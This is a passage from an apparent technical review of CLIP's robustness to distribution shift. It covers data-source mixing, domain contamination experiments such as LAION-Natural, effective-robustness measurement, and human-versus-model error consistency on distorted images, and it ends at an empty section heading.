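If variety were what mattered, pooling several sources should produce a more robust model than any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with CLIP models trained on six sources:

| Source | Origin | Image-text pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 |
| LAION | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 15.5 |
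| CC-12M | unspecified web pages | 9.6 |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 |
| Shutterstock | a stock-image seller | 15.5 |

No training source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest effective robustness on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC-12M and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same effective robustness. These results seem to reflect how well each source matches the test more than any general robustness. Shutterstock, for instance, sells many vector drawings, and RedCaps consists mostly of photographs.

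Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. An equal mixture of all six sources was less robust on each test than the best single source for that test. Averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each source gave the same line as training one model on the mixture, so researchers can predict the effect of adding a new source with little compute.

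Nguyen and colleagues explain the dilution with a linear model much like the one that explained the original line. Each training source has a direction θ that separates its two classes, and the original and shifted test sets have directions θ₁ and θ₂. As the amount of data and the number of dimensions grow together, the models trained on a source fall on a line through the point for random guessing, with slope

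$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each test set. Accuracies are again on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The number of training examples has cancelled out, so more of the same data moves a model along the line without changing the slope. Training on two sources replaces θ with a weighted average of their directions, and the slope of the mixture always lies between the two original slopes.

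Accuracy on the shifted test can rise even when mixing sources dilutes robustness. Suppose a first source gives scores of 1 and 0.9 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, or 84% on the original test and 82% on the shifted one. A second, equally noisy source of the same size gives 1 and 0.5. The mixture has a slope of 0.7, and doubling the data multiplies the original-test score by √2, so the scores are about 1.41 and 0.99, or 92% and 84%. Both accuracies are higher than with the first source alone, but the gap between them has grown from 2 points to 8. Doubling the first source instead would have given 92% and 90%.

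In practice, this means choosing sources well rather than collecting everything. The same model suggests that filtering a noisy source with an already robust model helps. That may be why LAION turned out well, since its creators used a CLIP model to discard images that did not match their text. These experiments used at most 30 million pairs, and nobody has repeated the full comparison at the scale of OpenAI's training set.

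Variety within a category is easier to control than variety between sources. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used LAIONet, a set of LAION images whose captions match ImageNet categories. A looser matching rule lets in more varied pictures of each category, so they built versions with stricter and looser rules, each the size of ImageNet-Captions. Models trained on the more varied versions were less biased towards common categories.

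Wen and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness. They measured how closely a model's accuracy on a category tracks the number of training pictures in it, not how much accuracy falls on sketches or new photographs. Their result makes it more plausible that variety itself contributes to robustness, but it doesn't fill the gap in Fang and colleagues' argument.

### Whether captions contribute after all

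*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) disputes the claim that captions and the contrastive loss add little. It uses the example of cows, which mostly appear on grass in training photographs. Cows vary much more in appearance than grass does, so the paper argues that a classifier trained on labels relies more on the grass. A contrastive model also has to distinguish one cow picture from another, so it has to learn about the cows themselves.

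In their mathematical version, each picture has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a core feature equal to *y* plus noise, and a background feature that almost always agrees with *y* in training but is random in the test. When the background feature varies little, a linear model trained on labels has a test accuracy of at most 2/3, and at most 1/3 on pictures where the background disagrees with the label. The contrastive model scores a picture by a weighted sum of the two features, with a weight of 1 + σ² on the core feature, where σ is the size of that feature's noise, and about 1 on the background.

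With σ = 1, the weights are 2 and 1. When the background agrees with the label, the signal is 2 + 1 = 3 against noise of size 2, so accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%. When it disagrees, the signal is 2 − 1 = 1, and accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The average is 81%, close to the 84% achievable with the core feature alone.

The extra weight σ² depends on captions that describe how this particular cow looks, and it disappears if they mention only the category. A second mechanism also needs detailed captions. Pictures of wolves may show bare trees in the background, and if the captions mention them, the model can learn that trees don't have to be green. Training on labels alone doesn't reward a model for learning this.

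Xue and colleagues tested the idea with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and found that captions describing the digits in detail made the contrastive model more robust. Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. In most of those tests, they trained a small network on top of fixed encoders that other researchers had trained. Replacing captions with labels lowered robustness there too. But the caption-trained models were less accurate on ordinary pictures, so their accuracy on the shifted sets was only about equal to that of the label-trained models.

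The two papers conflict more in their conclusions than in their findings. The captions in ImageNet-Captions come from Flickr titles and tags, which often describe the image poorly. One photograph, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". Under the theory of Xue and colleagues, text that adds little beyond the category should bring little robustness, so the experiments of Fang and colleagues leave open whether detailed captions would help. Those experiments do show that a model using captions only for labels can be as robust as a CLIP model trained on YFCC, so that level of robustness does not require training on the captions themselves. The evidence for the choice of images as a cause is much stronger. Rich captions remain a plausible second cause, but no one has yet demonstrated their effect at scale.

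### What fine-tuning does

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than a model trained specifically for it, so users often fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet's labels. Crabbé and colleagues measured accuracy before and after this fine-tuning. The effective robustness in the last column is calculated from their accuracies and their fitted line.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted sets (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
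|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 32 → 69 | 18 → 30 | 7 → 1 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 60 → 76 | 44 → 43 | 21 → 8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68 → 81 | 60 → 55 | 31 → 15 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75 → 85 | 72 → 67 | 38 → 21 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 74 → 84 | 66 → 66 | 33 → 22 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 79 → 85 | 76 → 71 | 38 → 25 |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy in every case and cut effective robustness, typically by about half. The weak YFCC model still benefited overall, because its accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 12 points. The three strongest OpenAI and DataComp models in the table gained 6 to 13 points on ImageNet but lost 5 points on the shifted sets.

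The likely reason is that fine-tuning reinforces any clue that predicts ImageNet's labels, including clues that work only in ImageNet. The argument about cows and grass applies here too, since the model is now learning from labels. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, so stopping early preserves more of it but sacrifices some ImageNet accuracy.

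Crabbé and colleagues also looked for signs of robustness inside the networks. In many of the robust CLIP models, a few of the image encoder's output values are far larger than the rest. Fine-tuning shrinks these outliers, and models trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions don't have them. The researchers propose the outliers as a sign of robustness that someone could check without access to the training data. The outliers correlate with robustness in the models tested, but this doesn't show that they cause it.

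## CLIP retrained without the test styles

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to which images it was trained on, but there are two possible explanations for that finding. The variety of web images may teach a model to recognise a dog in any style, including styles absent from its training data. Or the web may contain so many sketches and paintings that a test made of sketches is no longer a distribution shift. Benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a model can score well on sketches either by generalising to them or by having trained on them.

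Researchers can remove the test conditions from the training set, retrain CLIP from scratch and measure how much accuracy remains. A group based in Tübingen did this twice, removing close matches to individual test images in 2023 and a whole family of styles in 2024, and drew conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

### Removing close matches to the test pictures

For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed near-duplicate images from LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million. They measured how similar two images were by taking the cosine similarity of their outputs from an existing CLIP image encoder. Images that are alike in content and style score close to 1.

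They had reason to be suspicious. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. (Part of that difference may arise because a typical-looking sketch is both easier to recognise and easier to match.)

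The aim was to make LAION no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. For each test picture *t*, the researchers found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image *x* that was more similar to *t* than that:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6, a LAION image at 0.61 is removed and one at 0.59 is kept. ImageNet's training pictures were also added to LAION, with simple captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the closest permitted matches were the same in both sets.

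Doing this for six test sets at once removed 12.35 million of 201 million images. These are the accuracies, in percent, of CLIP models trained before and after the removal:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 44.0 | 44.4 |

Accuracy drops sizeably only on the two tests made of artworks and drawings, and most of it remains even there. Another model, trained with only the matches to ImageNet-Sketch removed, scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. The line for ImageNet models predicts a sketch score of about 14% at that ImageNet accuracy.

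Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance. That seems right, but their correction equalises only the distance to the closest training picture, not the number of pictures that are nearly as close. After the pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million LAION images still had more than 90% of the permitted similarity to some test sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The researchers also said they were not measuring performance on an unseen style, which would have required a program that could find every sketch in LAION. They weren't sure how such a program should treat tattoos, for example.

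### Sorting photographs from renditions

A year later, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built that program. They used the word *renditions* for paintings, drawings, clip art and similar images, and settled borderline cases by texture. A picture that preserved fine texture counted as natural, even if it was grainy or watermarked, while one with flat or simplified texture counted as a rendition. A third label, "ambiguous", covered pictures with elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, and pictures that consisted mainly of text.

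One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules. Two colleagues then relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of those images.

The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train several candidate classifiers, then chose one for detecting photographs and another for detecting renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. The team then ran both classifiers on the 200 million LAION images to create LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The other 64% of LAION went into neither set.

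At least 7.9% of LAION consisted of renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Looser thresholds give estimates of 13.9% and 1.2%. The test sets were also mixed. Of 1,000 hand-labelled pictures from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to contain only renditions, 859 clearly were renditions. The team therefore also ran the classifiers on the test sets and made cleaned versions.

### Accuracy with and without renditions

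The main comparison is between four CLIP models of the same design, each trained on about 57 million images. The researchers made two of the training sets, called LAION-Mix, by replacing 13 or 16 million photographs with renditions. The scores are average percentages on the cleaned tests, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
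| LAION-Mix, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Mix, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The researchers also trained models on smaller sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the model trained only on photographs was roughly 40% as accurate on most of the rendition tests as one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. This ratio barely changed as the training sets grew fourteenfold, so adding more photographs probably wouldn't close the gap.

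The comparison with LAION-Mix is better evidence than the comparison with the random sample, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks. Those images may be why the model trained on the random sample does nearly as well as those trained on the mixtures, even though the sample has a smaller share of clear renditions. Neither comparison controls for which objects appear in each set, so the added renditions may also have shown the model objects that are rare among the photographs.

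The researchers then varied the proportions while keeping the total fixed. Overall accuracy was best with between one rendition for every three photographs and equal numbers of each, according to the paper's text. A figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, which looks like the same range with the ratio reversed. Whichever version is correct, the best mixture for someone who cares equally about both kinds of picture has a larger share of renditions than the web supplies. The range held across training-set sizes, though having only 16 million renditions limited how far the team could test it.

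Another series of experiments added renditions to a fixed set of photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Still, adding a small number of renditions raised this accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

### Near-copies and whole styles

The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent once we count the renditions that remained after pruning. The team ran the new classifiers on the pruned 2023 training set and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions. That is about 12 million images, or three quarters of the clear renditions present before pruning. A LAION-Mix model reached 41% with a similar number of renditions, 13 million, although its training set was less than a third the size.

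The 2023 model was trained without the sketches that most resembled the test images, but its training set still contained millions of other sketches. A model trained on sketches of guitars and photographs of violins already knows the style of a violin sketch, even if the training set has no close match for it. The pruning experiment rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it did not remove domain contamination, the presence of other images in the test's style. The 2024 experiment was the first to remove it, and accuracy on renditions fell by more than half.

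### How much of the generalisation is an illusion

The data that Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected support a narrower claim than their phrase about an "illusion" of generalisation.

The model trained on photographs alone scored 17.8% on renditions, which is 45% of the score of the model trained on the random LAION sample. Random guessing would score at most 0.5% on any of the seven tests, since each has at least 200 categories. Renditions that the classifier missed may account for some of the 17.8%, because a 2% error rate in 57 million images would leave about a million of them in the training data. But they are unlikely to account for all of it, given how the extra photographs helped in the mixing experiments. The body of the paper is more moderate than the abstract and concedes that CLIP "does slightly generalize".

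CLIP's advantage over older models mostly disappears when it is retrained without the test styles. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on LAION-Natural had effective robustness much closer to that of ImageNet models than to that of models trained on renditions. "Illusion" is therefore a fair word for most of the new ability to handle unfamiliar styles that web images seemed to give CLIP. The retrained CLIP can still transfer a little to drawings, as ImageNet models always could.

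On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, models trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on LAION with its renditions included. Renditions such as cartoons therefore don't explain CLIP's robustness to unusual viewpoints and difficult photographs.

The ObjectNet result could still reflect another kind of contamination, because the retraining data excluded the test styles but kept images with unusual camera angles and cluttered rooms. The pruning experiment gives only limited reassurance. No ObjectNet picture had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and removing the 266,000 closest matches to ObjectNet lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%. But the sketch results showed that removing the closest matches can still leave many training examples of the test condition. A proper test would need a classifier for unusual viewpoints, which is a much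 vaguer category than drawings.

### Measuring from two starting points

All these measurements of effective robustness start from ImageNet accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues show how much that choice matters in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023). They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The CLIP models looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the models that looked more robust were less familiar with the reference test and scored lower on it, which lowered the ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted for them.

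Their remedy is to control for both references at once. If *a*₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and *a*₂ is accuracy on held-out pictures from the other training source, the expected accuracy β on the shifted test satisfies

$$\text{logit}(\beta)=w_1\,\text{logit}(a_1)+w_2\,\text{logit}(a_2)+b$$

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are numbers fitted to the models' results. This turns the usual line into a plane. For the comparison with LAION, the team fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs or on mixtures of the two. The LAION models had these average values of effective robustness, in points:

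| Shifted test | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The plane also worked fairly well for publicly released LAION models that were not used to fit it. Their average advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Similarly, networks trained on ImageNet had seemed unusually robust on the new CIFAR-10.2 pictures, but their advantage fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 when ImageNet accuracy was used as a reference alongside CIFAR-10 accuracy.

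Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers in this sense. The calculation is sound, but it is easy to read too much into it. Their LAION reference test consists of images held out from LAION, so it presumably includes some renditions. A model trained on sketches will do better on such a test, so the plane will predict a good score for it on ImageNet-Sketch. Subtracting that prediction from the actual score removes the benefit of training on sketches, which is the benefit in dispute. CLIP does about as well on sketches as one would expect from its accuracy on web images, which agrees with the domain-contamination account.

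The researchers acknowledge that the "shifted" tests may no longer be very shifted for such models. Their method also requires knowing each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

The 2024 experiment took 28 CLIP models and about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, so other researchers have looked for ways to avoid retraining. Li and colleagues instead chose test distortions that are rare on the web. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to erase certain styles from an existing CLIP model. They trained its image encoder so that another network could not tell DomainNet pictures, which cover several styles, from random noise. At the same time, they continued the model's ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities.

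After this unlearning, the model's accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model with only ordinary training. On ImageNet-Sketch, the difference was much smaller, at 30.7% compared with 31.5%. The model seems to have lost some of its ability to recognize DomainNet's pictures, but hardly any of its ability to recognize sketches in general. Its accuracy on ImageNet also fell by 3 points, so this kind of unlearning is a poor substitute for training a model that never saw the style.

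*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes sorting test pictures by how closely the pretrained model already matches each one to the name of its category. This match predicts success on new domains better than similarity between training and test images does, which is not very surprising, since CLIP classifies pictures by this kind of match. The sorting is useful for finding pictures that a model never learned to handle, but it can't show whether the model handles the others by generalising or because it trained on similar pictures.

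### Adding styles one at a time

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, came much closer than Fang and colleagues to isolating the effect of variety. They trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and images in selected styles from DomainNet (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very crude doodles called "quickdraw"). They used the same network and training procedure throughout and kept the dataset sizes comparable. For sketches, they tested every model on the same categories and varied the other training data.

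| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs and sketches of other DomainNet categories | 19.2 |
| The same, plus the four other styles | 28.1 |
| Photographs and sketches from outside DomainNet's categories | 27.1 |
| The same, plus the four other styles | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3 |

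More varied training data does help here. A model trained on clip art, paintings and the other styles, but no DomainNet sketches, closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point gap between the photographs-only model and the best one. A model also trained on sketches of unrelated objects closed 17.4 points.

Oddly, the table shows no benefit from training on sketches of other DomainNet categories. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model trained on sketches of only some categories may learn to assign every sketch to one of them. This shortcut could cause errors in the test, where those categories were among the possible answers. Sketches of objects that were not possible answers avoid this problem, and using them instead raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

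These results suggest that the pruned model of 2023 may have kept most of its accuracy through compositional generalisation, combining what it had learned about sketches from other sketches with what it had learned about violins from photographs. Kempf and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that needs further analysis. They also found that training on more styles made ordinary classifiers trained on labels more robust, although CLIP remained more robust than these, perhaps because of its richer captions.

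The benefit depends on how close the added styles are to the tested one. Clip art and sketches have much in common, but some of the added styles contributed little or lowered accuracy slightly. The researchers' largest training sets had about 10 million images, far fewer than LAION. The approach failed on the quickdraw doodles. One model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles in categories whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% in the other categories, even though its training data included those categories in every other style. In a similar network, doodles of an object shared fewer neurons with other depictions of it than those depictions shared with each other. The model had learned to recognize doodles partly as a separate skill, so what it learned from other styles did not carry over.

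## People and models on the same distorted images

Most of the test sets used to measure CLIP's robustness have no human scores, so nobody knows how hard their pictures are for people. Synthetic distortions make it easier to compare people and networks directly. A researcher can blur a photograph by a set amount, show the same image to both, and add more blur until one of them fails.

### Three networks in 2018

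*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three standard ImageNet networks on twelve distortions, using 82,880 judgements of single pictures. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and colour-swapped pictures. People were more accurate on the other ten distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. In strong noise, one network answered "bottle" to almost everything, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

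The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. One network learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to people. Training on distortions seemed to prepare networks for those distortions without giving them the general robustness that people have.

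### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 some models had been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 17 test sets. Twelve used the 2018 distortions at various strengths, including noise, blur, low contrast, rotation, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail) and three kinds of "eidolon", which scramble a picture locally. The other five were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and *cue-conflict* pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The sketches are a natural distribution shift and the rest are synthetic distortions.

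The team collected new human data even for the twelve old distortions. In 2018, different people had seen different pictures, so nobody could check whether they failed on the same ones.

Ninety observers made 85,120 judgements, with four to ten people per test set. Each observer sat in a darkened room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen, and practised on 320 undistorted pictures. In the test, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise called a mask. The observer then clicked one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. This design uses few people and many trials, which gives experimenters much better control over timing, eyesight and attention than an online study.

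The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks, 8 self-supervised ones, 5 adversarially trained ones and 5 vision transformers. The other ten, including CLIP, were trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures. An ImageNet model assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities for all the dog breeds to get one for "dog", did the same for the other 15 categories, and took the highest as the model's answer. They left out the undistorted pictures and any distortion so strong that people scored below 20%.

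### What a short glance makes fair

The networks in this study process a picture in a single pass from input to output. The brain also has feedback connections, through which later stages can influence earlier ones. Showing people each picture briefly, followed by a mask, limits how much this feedback can help, so their processing is closer to the networks' single pass.

The time limit probably lowers people's accuracy only slightly on easy pictures. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that people's accuracy after 100 milliseconds was already within 92% of their accuracy after two seconds. But those pictures were not blurred or noisy like these, and a longer look may help more when a picture is hard. An earlier title of *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) stated that people beat deep networks at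 this task "given enough time". Geirhos and colleagues concede that their observers might also have scored higher with more time. A model that "exceeds human accuracy" in their experiment beats people who had one glance. That is a reasonable standard for comparing mechanisms, but it understates how robust people are in ordinary life, where they can look again.

The short glance also does nothing to equalise experience. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that CLIP had seen many eidolons or cue-conflict pictures in training, but they think it had probably seen plenty of greyscale and low-contrast ones. (LAION-C later added human scores for distortions that are rare on the web.)

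### Accuracy and the size of the training set

Among three networks with roughly the same design, ResNet-50, accuracy rose with the amount of training data. The ordinary version, trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, averaged 55.9% over the 17 test sets. BiT-M, trained on 14 million pictures, averaged 65.4%, and SWSL, trained on 940 million, averaged 67.7%. The first, elevenfold increase in data came with almost 10 extra points, and the next, 67-fold increase with only about 2. The networks also differ in how they were trained, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of more data.

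People averaged about 69% on the distorted images, based on the scores for each test set in Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*. Noisy Student scored 82.9%, the best vision transformer 73.3% and CLIP 70.8%.

In a regression on all 52 models, those trained on datasets larger than ImageNet were significantly more accurate. Being a transformer had no significant effect on its own, but it did interact with dataset size. The regression only distinguished ImageNet-sized training sets from larger ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of each further increase in size.

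Models can reach human accuracy on these tests without extra training pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues found that XCiT-S12, a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, averaged 68.9% and beat people on ten of the 17 test sets. Altering the existing training pictures can also help. In the 2021 study, networks trained with SimCLR did unusually well on noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. Ordinary networks did just as well when trained on the same randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred copies, so the improvement came from the altered copies rather than the SimCLR method.

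People still did better than the models on five test sets: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs. All five remove fine surface detail or make it misleading. On edge drawings, people scored 87% and XCiT-S12 scored 38%.

### How to measure agreement on errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency as a version of Cohen's kappa (κ), an old statistic for agreement between raters. It treats every answer as simply right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is what two unrelated observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would reach by chance:

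$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right, they would be expected to agree on 82 pictures even if their errors were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

| Errors in common, out of ten each | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
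| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains κ using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result on some fraction of the pictures and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, κ equals the fraction copied, so a κ of 0.44 means that the model behaves as if it copied the person's result on 44% of the pictures.

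This reading fails when the accuracies differ, because κ then cannot reach 1. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and a person has 60%. They agree most when all the model's errors fall on images the person also gets wrong, which gives an observed agreement of 0.70. The expected agreement is 0.58, so κ cannot exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. If only one observer makes errors, κ is zero.

A high κ also doesn't prove that two observers work the same way. They could make the same errors for different reasons, just as two sorting programs can return identical lists by different methods. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

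### Whether models make human errors

In the 2020 study, people agreed far more than chance would predict on which pictures were hard. Agreement was even higher among sixteen ImageNet networks, but agreement between the networks and people was close to zero on cue-conflict pictures and edge drawings. Higher ImageNet accuracy did not make a network's errors more like people's.

The 2021 study tested whether more training data would. These are some of its averages over the 17 test sets:

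| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.28 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

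Accuracy rises by almost 40 points from the lowest model to the highest, but error consistency hardly rises with it. The SWSL network was trained on over 700 times as many images as the ordinary ResNet-50 and had practically the same error consistency. Training on more than ImageNet had a significant positive effect across the 52 models, but every model remained well short of the agreement between people. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports a related experiment in which the average κ was 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between models and people.

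The results differed between test sets, which the average does not show. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict pictures and blurred photographs, the more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and larger training sets improved both accuracy and error consistency. On sketches, CLIP and an SWSL model agreed with people more than with standard networks. On the other twelve test sets, more accurate models did not have higher error consistency.

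Part of this split may come from the ceiling on κ. People were still more accurate than the models on the five test sets where agreement improved, so a better model moved closer to human accuracy and its ceiling rose. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so each further gain in accuracy lowered the ceiling. XCiT-S12 scored 98.9% on low-contrast pictures, while people scored 66.1%. With all contrast levels treated as a single test, κ could not have exceeded 0.04, however human-like the model's few errors were. Klein and colleagues point out that a model can look less human simply because it is more accurate. They add that the 2021 study often compared models and people with very different accuracies, whereas the people it compared with each other had more similar accuracies.

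Klein and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of the published values by randomly resampling the trials and repeating the calculation 10,000 times. Humans still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with humans, and CLIP was still the best model. But the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so a difference such as 0.208 versus 0.211 is not meaningful. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but each distortion level in the 2021 data had only 160 to 640 pictures.

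### Noisy Student and CLIP

Noisy Student was 12 points more accurate than CLIP, but its error consistency (κ) with humans was much lower, at 0.169 against 0.281. The ceiling on κ may explain some of the gap. Both models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, so the quantity of data can't fully explain why CLIP's errors were more human-like. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other explanations.

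One explanation was that CLIP had better labels, since about 6% of ImageNet's are wrong. The researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet, then trained new ResNet-50 networks on the new labels, using CLIP's top answer for one network and its full list of probabilities for another. Neither did noticeably better than an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that labelling errors weren't holding ordinary networks back. The experiment didn't test whether CLIP's training images mattered, because the new networks still used ImageNet's.

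The version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder did poorly on almost every distortion except high-pass filtering, which counts against the other explanation, that CLIP's contrastive training objective alone makes it robust. The researchers conclude that neither the transformer nor the objective is enough alone and that the combination matters, but they do not explain why.

The ResNet-50 version did poorly on the distorted images, although Crabbé and colleagues found a CLIP model of the same design quite robust to natural shifts. The training that helped with artworks and unusual photographs did little for synthetic distortions. This is consistent with Taori and colleagues, who found mostly weak correlations between robustness to natural shifts and robustness to synthetic ones.

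The content of the training pictures affects which errors a model makes. Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a quite different design but was also trained on ImageNet. The two networks' error consistency was between 0.56 and 0.74 on the five test sets without varying distortion strengths (sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and repainted photographs). They also compared the ordinary ResNet-50 with an identical network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which painting styles replace the original textures. Error consistency was only 0.09 on repainted photographs and 0.10 on edge drawings, though it remained at 0.67 on silhouettes. The researchers suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. If so, adding more pictures with those shortcuts would do little to make errors human-like, though different pictures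 might help a lot.

### Shape bias and adversarial training

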